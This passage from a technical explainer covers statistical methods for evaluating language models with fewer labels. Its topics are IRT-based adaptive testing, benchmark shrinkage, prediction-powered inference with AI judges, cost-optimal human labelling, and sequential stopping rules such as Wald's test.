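IRT scoring accounts for most of the improvement in rank prediction, and adaptive selection accounts for most of the reduction in noise. With 500 items, the rank errors were much closer, at 9.1 for plain accuracy and 8.3 for the adaptive test.

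The adaptive test also avoided mislabelled questions, with 0.01 on average compared with 0.75 in a test of 100 random MMLU questions. Strong models are often marked wrong on a question with an incorrect answer key, so the question has low discrimination and is rarely selected. This is an advantage over the active testing methods that gave mislabelled reviews large weights. However, a question that strong models genuinely get wrong can also have low discrimination, and the test will then avoid it too.

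Li, Ma and colleagues (*Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking*, 2024; ICML 2025) replaced the IRT formula with a neural network that predicts a model's score on each prompt from the model's scores so far and the text of the prompts. They trained a second network by reinforcement learning to choose the next prompt, rewarding choices that improved the predictions for the prompts not yet run.

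With 100 MMLU questions, the average error was 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the tinyBenchmarks questions and IRT tool. Most of the gain came from prediction. A plain average over 100 random questions was off by 4.2 points, and predicting the other answers reduced this to 1.8, with the questions still chosen at random. Simpler rules that picked the most uncertain or most informative prompt did poorly because they chose from too narrow a range of prompts.

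### How far benchmarks can shrink

Hugging Face reports that evaluators can shrink static benchmarks, in which a model answers a list of questions, by a factor of 100 to 200, but agent benchmarks by only 2 to 3.5. These figures come from papers that measured different things. The article credits the 100-to-200-fold figure to Perlitz and colleagues, who shrank HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, and kept the models in nearly the same order. Its figure for the Open LLM Leaderboard, from 29,000 questions to 180, comes from Maia Polo and colleagues, who measured errors in the scores themselves. They found that 30 questions from each of six datasets were enough, although they released a version with 100 from each.

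A benchmark subset can preserve the ranking of models more easily than their scores. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that a subset can preserve the overall ranking while distorting the gaps between models or reversing the order of models with close scores. They conclude that no compression ratio is safe for every benchmark.

The large ratios are also due in large part to the size of the original benchmarks. Going from 14,000 MMLU questions to 100 is a 140-fold reduction, but random sampling also works with far fewer than 14,000. Since 100 random questions give a 4.2-point error, about 440 should bring it down to 2 points. The past results therefore reduce the number of questions needed by a factor of about four, and the remaining factor of about 30 comes from using a sample instead of the whole benchmark.

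Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to cut: two that Hugging Face lists contain only 45 and 50, so a 100-fold reduction would leave less than one task. Each task is also a long run whose outcome can change from one attempt to the next. The 2-to-3.5-fold figure, which the article attributes to Ndzomga, comes from keeping only tasks that past agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. This fits the information formula, since P(1 − P) stays between 0.21 and its maximum of 0.25 in that range. But the discarded tasks are those that most agents pass or most fail, so the pass rate on the remaining tasks is not an estimate of the pass rate on the whole benchmark.

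### Models that break the pattern

All these predictions depend on the new model resembling the old ones. They are therefore most likely to be wrong for a model that fails in a new way, which is also the kind of model an evaluator most needs to catch.

An adaptive test can fail to detect such a model. Suppose a pool has 8,000 easy questions of difficulty −2 and 2,000 hard ones of difficulty 1, all with a discrimination of 1.5. A new chatbot gets half the hard questions right, as the formula predicts for a model with an ability of 1. But a faulty search tool makes it fail 10% of the easy questions, where the formula predicts 1.1%. Its true failure rate across the pool is 18%. The test picks hard questions because they are far more informative about the chatbot's ability, so it estimates an ability of about 1 and a failure rate of about 10.9%. Labelling more hard questions makes the evaluator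 more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested how much it matters whether a new model resembles earlier ones. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In one experiment, they used results from a random three-quarters of the models to predict the scores of the rest. In another, they used results from the weaker half to predict the scores of the top 30%, which is closer to what happens when a company releases a better model. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

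| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample plus regression on past results | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks method | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample plus corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression on earlier models' results was one of the best methods when the new model was similar to the earlier ones, but one of the worst when it was stronger. Quadrupling the number of questions barely helped with stronger models, because most of the regression's error was bias. The tinyBenchmarks method did much better on stronger models, but it was no longer more accurate than a plain random sample.

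Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each model resembled the earlier ones. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions by chance, so their similarity is the share of the remaining 32% on which they also agree. Nearly every method that used past results had larger errors for models that were less similar to the earlier ones.

They conclude that no method beats a random sample twice as large. Their averages support this for stronger models, where the best method was off by 4.0 points with 50 questions and random sampling was off by 3.1 points with 100. For similar models, though, the best method did slightly better with 50 questions than random sampling did with 100, with errors of 2.7 and 3.3 points.

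Unfamiliar models don't always cause this much trouble. Maia Polo and colleagues tried 40 models specialised in fields such as biology, finance and code, and their IRT-based selection was only slightly less accurate than usual. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) found that their regression method generally remained the best when they held out whole families of models. But they advise against using it on models much better or worse than the earlier ones, because such models may pass or fail every selected question. Li and colleagues trained their method on one group of models, such as proprietary ones, and tested it on the other. It still beat random sampling but needed more prompts to reach the same accuracy.

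### Updating, abstaining and adding random questions

Defenders of these methods know about the problem and recommend refreshing the item parameters with results from newer models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that if none of the earlier models solved a group of questions, the formula assigns them all the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model will quickly reach that group, and the test will then have no basis for choosing among the questions. Refreshing the parameters fixes this, but someone has to run newer models on many items first. It also comes too late for the first model whose results don't follow the earlier pattern.

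An evaluator can also decline to use predictions that look unreliable. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark from its scores on other benchmarks, and uses disagreement between several predictors to help estimate how reliable each prediction is. An evaluator could then run the benchmarks with the least reliable predictions. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence of reliability, because predictors trained on results from the same earlier models can make the same errors.

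Adding random questions is the best protection of the three. In the example of the faulty search tool, 50 random questions would typically include four failures on easy questions, where the formula predicts fewer than one. The chance of seeing no such failures is about 1.5%. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same adaptive selection rule to safety tests. Random questions matter even more there, because an unexpected failure on an easy question may be the most important result.

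Random questions can also correct the estimate. Zhang and colleagues' corrected method, which they call augmented inverse propensity weighting, amounts to

θ̂ = (average prediction over the pool) + (average of label minus prediction over the random sample)

The predictions in the example average 10.9%. The labels in a random sample of 400 would average about 18%, so the correction adds about 7.1 points and raises the estimate to about 18%. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.76 points, compared with 1.92 for a plain average of the same labels, so the old results still help a little even though they are badly wrong about the easy questions.

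Zhang and colleagues refit the predictor to each new model's results, which keeps useless past results from adding much noise. Because they fit and correct with the same sample, the estimate can have a small bias that disappears as the sample grows. The method beat the plain average on 18 of 19 benchmarks, even when the new models were stronger than the earlier ones. But the gain was modest, with error falling by 12.6% with 50 questions and 2.3% with 200, equivalent to saving roughly a quarter and about a twentieth of the labels, respectively.

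### When past results save expert time

Li and colleagues say they want to reduce the cost of running models, not the cost of labels. When people have to judge every new reply, results from earlier models reduce the number of human labels needed, but only if people have already judged those models' replies to the same prompts by the same standard.

Li and colleagues included one benchmark of this kind, a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. With 40 of the 80 prompts, their method's average error was 3.4 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a plain average of random prompts. That difference is well within random variation. Using the predictions with randomly chosen prompts raised the error to 5.2 points. The data covered only six models, which is very little to learn from, and the researchers filled in missing votes with the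 network's own predictions.

Companies' own records are often even less suitable. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) calls past data *sparse* when few models have results on a task, and *unpaired* when different models answered mostly different questions. Expert labels on live conversations are usually both sparse and unpaired, since each customer's question went to whichever chatbot was running that day. A predictor that reads the question text can make guesses about questions no earlier model answered. When Li and colleagues withheld all past results for 15 of MMLU's 57 subjects, their method still beat the alternatives, but it was less accurate than with a full record.

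Creating a full record from scratch would rarely save more labels than it uses. Suppose the company has experts label 30 older models' answers to 2,000 questions. That is 60,000 labels, or 5,000 hours at five minutes each. If the record saves 100 of the 400 labels each new model needs, the company will have to evaluate 600 new models to save 60,000 labels.

The standard for failing an answer also has to stay the same. Ling and colleagues say that the judges, prompts and model settings should not change between the full and the shortened evaluation. If the old raters marked only catastrophic answers as failures and the new ones also mark bad answers, failure rates predicted from the old labels will be far too low. A correction based on a random sample of new labels fixes the average, but the old results then save fewer labels.

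A company with only three or four earlier chatbots can't reliably fit an IRT model. But if those chatbots all answered the same questions, the company can put the questions that any of them failed in one stratum and the rest in another, then sample from both. The estimate stays unbiased even if the new chatbot fails on questions that all the earlier ones got right.

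## How far can an AI judge replace human labels?

An AI judge can save expert time even when there is no record of how people judged earlier models. It can label all 10,000 of the new chatbot's answers for much less than experts would charge. The simplest way to use it is to report the share of answers it labels as failures.

Suppose the judge mislabels 300 of the answers, missing 200 of the 680 failures and flagging 100 acceptable answers. It then reports 480 + 100 = 580 failures, or 5.8%. An evaluator who treated its labels like a human's would calculate a 95% confidence interval of 5.3% to 6.3%, which excludes the true rate of 6.8%. Having the judge label another 100,000 answers would only narrow the interval around 5.8%, because the average of its labels estimates how often it flags an answer, not how often the chatbot fails.

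The gap depends on two properties of the judge. Its *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of failures it flags, here 480/680 = 70.6%. Its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of acceptable answers it passes, here 9,220/9,320 = 98.9%. The share it flags is

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

With these values, the judge overestimates failure rates below about 3.5% and underestimates higher ones. It also shrinks the difference in failure rates between any two chatbots to about 70% of its true size, even if its error rates are the same for both.

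An AI judge's errors often favor some models over others, which can distort a ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, used Llama 3 70B's answers to MMLU questions as the answer key for ten leading models. Llama was right on 79% of the questions, yet the ranking was badly out of order. A better model correctly answers more of the questions the judge gets wrong, and each of those answers is marked wrong. If the models being judged also correctly answer every question the judge gets right, this completely reverses their ranking.

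### Adding a correction from human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) measures the judge's bias and removes it. People label a uniform random sample of the answers that the judge has labelled. If y is the human label and g the judge's, the estimate is

θ̂ = (average of g over the pool) + (average of y − g over the sample)

A sample of 400 will typically contain 12 of the judge's errors: eight missed failures and four false alarms. The correction is then (8 − 4)/400, or +1 percentage point, which raises the estimate from 5.8% to 6.8%. The corrected estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the judge's average cancels out. Zhang and colleagues' correction for predictions from earlier models has the same form.

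A good judge makes the estimate more precise because y − g is usually 0. It is +1 for 2% of answers and −1 for 1%, so its variance is 0.03 − 0.01² = 0.0299, compared with 0.0634 for the human labels. With 400 human labels, the standard error falls from 1.26 percentage points to 0.86. Reaching 0.86 without the judge would take about 850 human labels.

If the judge is poor, though, y − g can vary more than y does, and the correction makes the estimate worse. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge's labels a weight, λ:

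θ̂ = (average of y over the sample) + λ × (average of g over the pool − average of g over the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. When the pool is much larger than the sample, the best weight is Cov(y, g)/Var(g), and the variance is

θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. Here λ is 0.81 and ρ² is 0.56, so tuning lowers the standard error only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.83. It matters more with worse judges.

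### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

Another approach comes from epidemiology, where researchers estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Solving the equation for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

θ̂ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The evaluator estimates Se and Sp from human-labelled answers. With the true values of Se and Sp, the chatbot's estimated failure rate is (0.058 − 0.0107)/(0.706 − 0.0107) = 6.8%, which matches its true rate.

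With 400 human labels, however, the standard error is 1.11 points, only slightly below the 1.26 without a judge. The method uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out the share of failures that people found. It also divides by Se + Sp − 1, a measure of judge quality called *Youden's J*, which magnifies errors in the estimate more when the judge is weaker. J is 0.70 here and would be 0 for a judge that flagged answers at random.

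Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator unless the judge is perfect. Under their assumptions, no method is more precise for yes-or-no labels than PPI with the best λ. A maximum-likelihood estimate, which fits the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, is equally precise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a constrained version of maximum likelihood that can let the error rates differ between groups of outputs.

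Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a random 10% of the 414 to 494 votes per pair as the human labels. The judges' raw averages were sometimes so biased that the nominal 90% intervals never contained the true rate. The corrected intervals nearly always had at least the intended coverage, but their widths differed greatly:

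- 27 to 30 percentage points for PPI++
- 35 to 44 points for ordinary PPI
- 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen

An ordinary 90% interval from the same 41 to 49 human votes, with no judge, would be about 23 to 26 points wide. These judges, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added nothing.

### Reusing the judge's error rates for a new model

With the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a company can measure an AI judge's sensitivity and specificity once and then evaluate every later chatbot without new human labels, provided that neither rate depends on which chatbot is being judged.

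Suppose the new chatbot's true failure rate is 9.0%, and its mistakes are more fluent, so the judge catches only half of them. The judge then flags about 5.5% of its answers. Correcting that figure with the old sensitivity of 70.6% gives an estimate of 6.3%, which makes the new chatbot look better than the old one, at 6.8%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Both judges in the study were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The table gives the estimated difference in percentage points, and a negative number wrongly favours Qwen.

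| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using the same judge error rates for both models made the raw error much larger, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave intervals more than 90 points wide. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size. On mathematics questions, where the two models were nearly tied, shared error rates again gave a confident preference for Qwen, even though the judges' measured quality didn't clearly differ between the models.

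Fiedler recommends checking J for each model before sharing error rates. The check is sensible, but it requires human labels for each model, and sharing error rates was meant to avoid that expense.

An evaluator can also use the judge's error rates to test whether a chatbot's failure rate is below a limit, such as 10%. If the chatbot failed on exactly 10% of answers, this judge would flag about 8.0%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets the passing threshold below that figure to allow for uncertainty about the judge. With 400 human labels and a 5% risk of passing a chatbot that should fail, the threshold is about 6.3%, so a chatbot with 5.8% of its answers flagged passes. Most of the reduction comes from uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity, since only about 27 of the 400 labeled answers are failures. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that PPI has more power to certify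 a good model, but they prefer their method because it shows why a judge is unsuitable.

### How many of the judged answers should people label?

PPI leaves open how to divide a budget between the judge and people. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work this out from the costs. The judge labels every answer the evaluator draws, and a person also labels each one with some probability π. An answer contributes g to the average if no person labels it, and

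g + (y − g)/π

if a person does. Dividing by π is the usual inverse-probability weighting, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Zrnic and Candès had introduced this estimator under the name *active statistical inference*, but they took the ratio of human to machine labels as given.

Start with the same probability for every answer. Let V be the variance of the human labels and M the judge's mean squared error, which for yes-or-no labels is just its error rate. Let c be the price of a judge label as a fraction of a human one. With T judged answers, the variance of the estimate is

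(V − M + M/π) / T

and the cost, measured in human labels, is T(π + c). The cost of reaching a given precision is therefore proportional to

(π + c)(V − M + M/π)

Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on π: (V − M)π, which rises with π, and cM/π, which falls. Their sum is smallest at

π = √(cM / (V − M))

For the chatbot, V is 0.0634 and M is 0.03. Suppose a label from the judge costs a hundredth as much as one from a person, or about 4 cents if an expert takes five minutes at $47 an hour. Then the share of answers that people label is π = √(0.01 × 0.03/0.0334) = 9.5%. To match the precision of 400 human labels, the judge labels about 2,210 answers and people label 209 of them. The total cost is equivalent to 209 + 22 = 231 human labels, or 58% of the human-only budget.

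The saving depends heavily on the judge's error rate, as the table shows for this chatbot with ordinary PPI.

| Judge's error rate | Judged answers people should label | Cost compared with human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 24% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 42% |
| 3% | 9.5% | 58% |
| 4% | 13.1% | 73% |
| 5% | 19.3% | 87% |
| 6% | 42.2% | 99% |

A cheaper judge helps less than a better one. If the 3% judge were free, the cost would fall only from 58% to 47%, because people would still have to label enough answers to measure its bias.

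A judge that is right on 94% of answers saves almost no human labels here. Only 6.8% of the answers are failures, so a judge that labels every answer "acceptable" agrees with people 93.2% of the time. Its failure rate estimate for the pool is 0%, and the correction is the share of failures that people find in the sample. The PPI estimate is therefore identical to the human-only estimate, and the money spent on the judge is wasted. You can't tell from an agreement rate, such as the 66% between GDPval's automatic grader and its experts, how many labels a judge can save.

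### Sending people the answers the judge is likely to get wrong

People's time is worth more on answers where the judge is unreliable. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best probability for each answer is

π(x) = √(c × u(x) / (V − M))

where u(x) is the judge's expected squared error on answer x, or its chance of being wrong if the labels are yes or no. If the formula would give some answers a probability above 1, people label all of them and the probabilities for the rest change slightly.

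Suppose the judge is wrong on 1% of the 8,000 easy answers and 11% of the 2,000 hard ones, which is still 3% overall. Of the answers the judge has labelled, people then label about 5.5% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones. The cost falls from 58% of the human-only budget to 43%.

That result is less impressive next to Neyman allocation, which needed 185 human labels, or 46% of the budget, to match 400 uniformly sampled ones without any judge. An evaluator who can already sort the answers into easy and hard therefore gains little from this judge. The active rule also adds a risk. Each easy answer that people label has a weight of about 18, so a single judge error among them moves the estimate by nearly one percentage point. About 43% of samples would contain no such error, and the usual confidence interval would then be too narrow.

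In their first experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on 1,073 Chatbot Arena prompts. They took the best labelling probabilities from comparisons of other models. Active labelling needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of 5 percentage points. However, the labels came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave ten verdicts on each pair of answers, rather than from people. The judge was a small Gemma model that the researchers had trained to predict Gemini's verdicts, so the two probably agreed more than a company could expect its judge and its own experts to agree.

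The attributed question-answering experiment did use human labels for whether each answer was correct and supported by its cited document. The cheap judge was an 11-billion-parameter model trained to check whether one text supports another. The researchers used 200 human labels to measure the judge before applying either rule. Both rules still beat human labels alone, but by less than in the first experiment.

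Actively choosing which answers humans label added little to the best fixed rate on the question-answering data or on the full set of Chatbot Arena prompts. It clearly helped on a subset containing only the quarter of prompts where the judge was most certain and the quarter where it was least certain. An ideal rule that used the judge's actual errors often did far better, so active choice is limited by how well it predicts where the judge will be wrong. The fixed rate needs no such predictions and is the safer starting point.

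### Why a weak judge can't save more than half the labels

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what any correction can achieve. They first showed that for yes-or-no labels, no unbiased estimate can beat PPI with the best λ. Even with unlimited judge labels, the judge therefore multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then showed that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge makes at least as many mistakes in judging as the target model makes in its task. The multiplier is then at most two, so the judge can replace at most half the human labels.

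Counting the errors explains most of this. The judge's mistakes are the failures it misses plus its false alarms, and the target model's failures are those the judge misses plus those it catches. Missed failures count toward both totals, so if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, its false alarms must at least equal the failures it catches. At most half of the answers it flags are then real failures.

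For the chatbot, the best judge of this kind would catch all 680 failures and flag 680 acceptable answers by mistake. PPI++ would set λ to 0.5, ρ² would be 0.46, and 215 human labels with the judge would give as precise an estimate as 400 without it. This judge agrees with people on 93.2% of answers. The judge that never reports a failure has the same agreement rate but saves no labels.

The limit rests on several assumptions:

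- Both the judge and the target model are right at least half the time.
- People label a uniform random sample.
- The evaluator wants an unbiased estimate and has to learn the judge's error rates afresh for each model.

Reusing old error rates avoids the limit but takes the risk that Fiedler found. Dorner and colleagues showed that the limit also applies to PPI with judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. They also relaxed the assumption about the judge's quality. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the target model, the limit for PPI becomes 2/ε. The chatbot's judge makes 300 mistakes to the chatbot's 680, so its limit is about 4.5, well above its actual multiplier of about 2.3.

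Judging can be much easier than answering. A judge given the company's refund policy may spot an invented rule even if the chatbot couldn't avoid inventing it. Evaluators of small, cheap models can also use a much stronger model as the judge. The limit matters most for the newest models, because no clearly better judge exists for them.

In experiments with yes-or-no labels on MMLU, the multiplier exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbots' replies, GPT-4's multiplier came close to two in some cases but never reached it. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, the multiplier rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. Dorner and colleagues also found that earlier studies of PPI rarely increased the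 effective sample size by more than 50% and never by as much as 100%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' 40% figure corresponds to a multiplier of 2.5. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because they chose unevenly which answers got the expensive label, and their judge had learned to imitate the model that supplied those labels.

### Whether a judge beats careful human sampling

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) report more pessimistic results for current models in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They had eight models judge one another's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, which made 56 pairs of judge and target. Correcting for the judge's error rates needed fewer human labels than random sampling in only six pairs, and the best multiplier was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, no pair saved any labels.

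Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its judgements of GPT-5.5's answers, but its multiplier was 0.25, meaning that using its judgements would take four times as many human labels as ignoring them. GPT-5.5 was right on 80.5% of the questions, so a judge could score well by accepting nearly every answer.

The correction method explains part of this poor result. Choi and colleagues used the Rogan–Gladen formula, which can do worse than using no judge, whereas PPI++ would give a useless judge a weight near zero. On the other hand, they assumed an ideal mix of right and wrong answers for measuring the judge and left out the cost of finding those answers. They also used the benchmarks' answer keys in place of human labels.

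Each of the six successful judges is worth its fees only if a human label costs more than a certain amount. The calculated thresholds ranged from 9 cents to $21.55. At $4 per label, four of the six would save money.

Choi and colleagues also tried sorting the target model's answers into strata by its stated confidence. The models were mostly overconfident, but this doesn't bias a stratified estimate. With 200 labels allocated by stratum size, the typical error for GPT-5.5 was 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a uniform sample. This reduction in error is equivalent to saving about a fifth of the labels, without paying for a judge.

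### Small sets of human labels

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels a judge is worth. If people label n of the N answers that the judge has labelled, the effective number is

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

With 50 human labels and 1,000 judged answers, the effective sample size is about 62 if ρ² is 0.2, 81 if it is 0.4 and 116 if it is 0.6. In Arawjo's simulations of significance tests, the average multiplier was about 1.5 at a ρ² of 0.4 and 2.3 at 0.6. At 0.2, the gain was only 6% in the worst setting, because the evaluator also has to estimate λ. Arawjo therefore recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2.

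The correction is necessary even when the judge agrees closely with people. In one simulated comparison of two equally good systems, uncorrected judge labels produced a false finding about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The judge's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (which allows for chance agreement), was 0.81, conventionally called "almost perfect". These false findings arise when the judge's bias favours one system. For example, a judge that scores longer answers higher will penalise a new prompt that makes answers shorter.

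Arawjo suggests at least 30 human labels for each system and sets an absolute minimum of 15. For rare failures, 30 is too few. If the chatbot's judge errs on 3% of answers, a sample of 30 has a 40% chance of containing none of its errors. The correction and its estimated standard error would then both be zero, and the evaluator would report 5.8% with no allowance for the judge's mistakes.

As a safeguard for this case, Arawjo proposes adding two imaginary labels to the sample, one where the judge missed a failure and one where it raised a false alarm. The estimate stays at 5.8%, but the margin of error becomes about 9 percentage points, which more fairly reflects what 30 labels can establish.

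The human labels used to correct the judge's results also have to be separate from those used to improve the judge. If engineers revise the judge's prompt until it agrees with a set of 400 labels, the judge's error rate will be lower on those 400 than on the rest of the pool, and a correction based on them will be too small.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Some evaluators want to stop collecting human labels once a judge has proved reliable. Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed a test for this purpose in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The test requires at least three human raters and 50 to 100 cases that they have all labelled. It checks whether the judge is as good an alternative as recruiting another person, given that the judge is cheaper. A related score is the probability that the judge's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen rater's,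 for example by being at least as close to the majority label.

This comparison is fairer than requiring a judge to match a single answer key, because people disagree too. Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four ways of prompting on ten datasets. On each of nine datasets, at least one combination passed. Because they tried so many combinations, this result is better evidence that a suitable judge often exists than that any particular judge will pass.

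A judge can pass the test and still give a biased estimate of the failure rate. In the earlier example where experts disagreed about 1,250 of the chatbot's answers, a judge that always sided with the majority would be closer to the majority than the average expert is. But it would report a failure rate of 4.3%, while the average expert would report 6.8%. Running the judge on more answers wouldn't change this 2.5-point gap. An evaluator who wants the rate the average expert would report therefore still needs human labels from a random sample.

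## When is it safe to stop labelling?

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator fixes the number of labels in advance, which wastes expert time when the result is obvious early. If a company will release its chatbot only if the failure rate is below 10%, and 25 of the first 50 answers are failures, it doesn't need the other 350 labels. In a close case, the planned labels may not be enough to reach a conclusion. The evaluator could address both problems by checking the results during labelling and stopping once they are clear, but the usual tests and confidence intervals are valid only if the results don't affect the sample size.

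### False alarms from repeated looks

Suppose the chatbot fails on exactly 10% of answers, and an evaluator tests whether the rate differs from 10%. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the evaluator tests at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the risk rises to about 14%. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm, though these chances overlap because later tests reuse the earlier labels. With ten tests the risk is about 19%, as Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969. With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is certain eventually.

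Simulations of AI evaluations show the same problem. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) compared two equally good systems, checking an ordinary 95% interval after each batch and stopping if it favoured the first system. This happened in 16.4% of runs, whereas a single check would have favoured the first system in 2.5%. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) ranked six equally good models, checking the results 200 times. Ordinary methods made an error in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with less than 4% when there was one planned check.

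Early stopping also biases the estimate. An evaluator might label one answer, stop if it is acceptable and otherwise label a second. If the true failure rate is 10%, the estimate is 0% in 90% of cases, 50% in 9% and 100% in 1%, for an average of 5.5%.

An evaluator who plans the checks in advance can control the risk of a false alarm by using a stricter test at each one. Stuart Pocock's 1977 rule keeps the overall risk at 5% across five checks by testing at about the 1.6% level each time. Other methods let the evaluator check after every label.

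### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* for quality control in the 1940s. It chooses between two failure rates, here a tolerable 5% and an intolerable 10%. After each label, the evaluator updates the ratio

(probability of the labels so far if the rate is 10%) / (probability if it is 5%)

The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and each acceptable answer multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947. For a 5% risk of error each way, the evaluator stops labelling when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 or falls to 1/19. At 19 the evaluator concludes that the failure rate is intolerable, and at 1/19 that it is tolerable.

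The threshold of 19 follows from the definition of the ratio. Any series of labels that ends at the upper threshold is at least 19 times as probable under a 10% rate as under a 5% rate. So if such series have a total probability of 95% when the rate is 10%, their total probability is at most 95%/19 = 5% when the rate is 5%.

Taking logarithms turns the rule into two straight lines. After n labels, the evaluator stops if the number of failures is at least 3.94 + 0.0724n or at most 0.0724n − 3.94. At 100 labels, the evaluator stops if there are 12 or more failures, or three or fewer. The test can end after five labels if all five are failures, but a chatbot needs at least 55 labels to pass.

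The average length depends on how fast the logarithm of the ratio moves. If the true rate is 5%, the average change per label is

0.05 × ln 2 + 0.95 × ln 0.947 = −0.0167

Wald's test stops when the logarithm of the likelihood ratio reaches about 2.94 or −2.94. If the true failure rate is 5%, each label lowers the logarithm by 0.0167 on average. Since 5% of runs end at the wrong threshold, the average final value is −0.9 × 2.94 = −2.65, so the test needs an average of about 2.65/0.0167, or 160 labels. If the true rate is 10%, the same calculation gives about 130. A fixed sample with the same error rates needs about 290. The real averages for Wald's test are slightly higher than these estimates, because the last label usually moves the logarithm a little past the threshold. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer labels on average at either of the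 two true rates.

Single runs can last much longer than average. Even at a true rate of 5%, roughly one run in eight needs more than 290 labels. The running example's 6.8% is harder to decide because it lies between the test's two rates, 5% and 10%. Runs at 6.8% average about 230 labels, but more than a quarter need over 290, and about one in ten needs over 500. The chatbot passes about 63% of the time, and Wald's error limits don't apply to it because they cover only rates of 5% or less and 10% or more. A company that can't afford a long run can set a maximum number of labels and fail any chatbot still undecided at that point. This never raises the risk of passing a bad chatbot, but it fails more good ones.

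### Bets against a hypothesis

Wald's ratio also has a meaning in terms of gambling, which leads to a more general method. Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 10% or more. Each acceptable answer multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.95/0.90 = 1.056, and each failure halves it. If the rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1

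so the bet is fair, and at higher rates it loses money on average. The bettor's wealth is Wald's ratio turned upside down.

If the wealth ever reaches $20, the evaluator can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. Suppose the hypothesis is true, and many bettors each start with $1 and stop if they reach $20. Fair or losing bets can't raise their average wealth above $1. But if more than 5% of them reached $20, their money alone would bring the average above 0.05 × $20 = $1. So at most 5% ever reach $20, however often they check their wealth and whatever makes them stop. This is Ville's inequality. An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that, like the wealth, is never negative and has an average of at most 1 under any stopping rule if the hypothesis is true.

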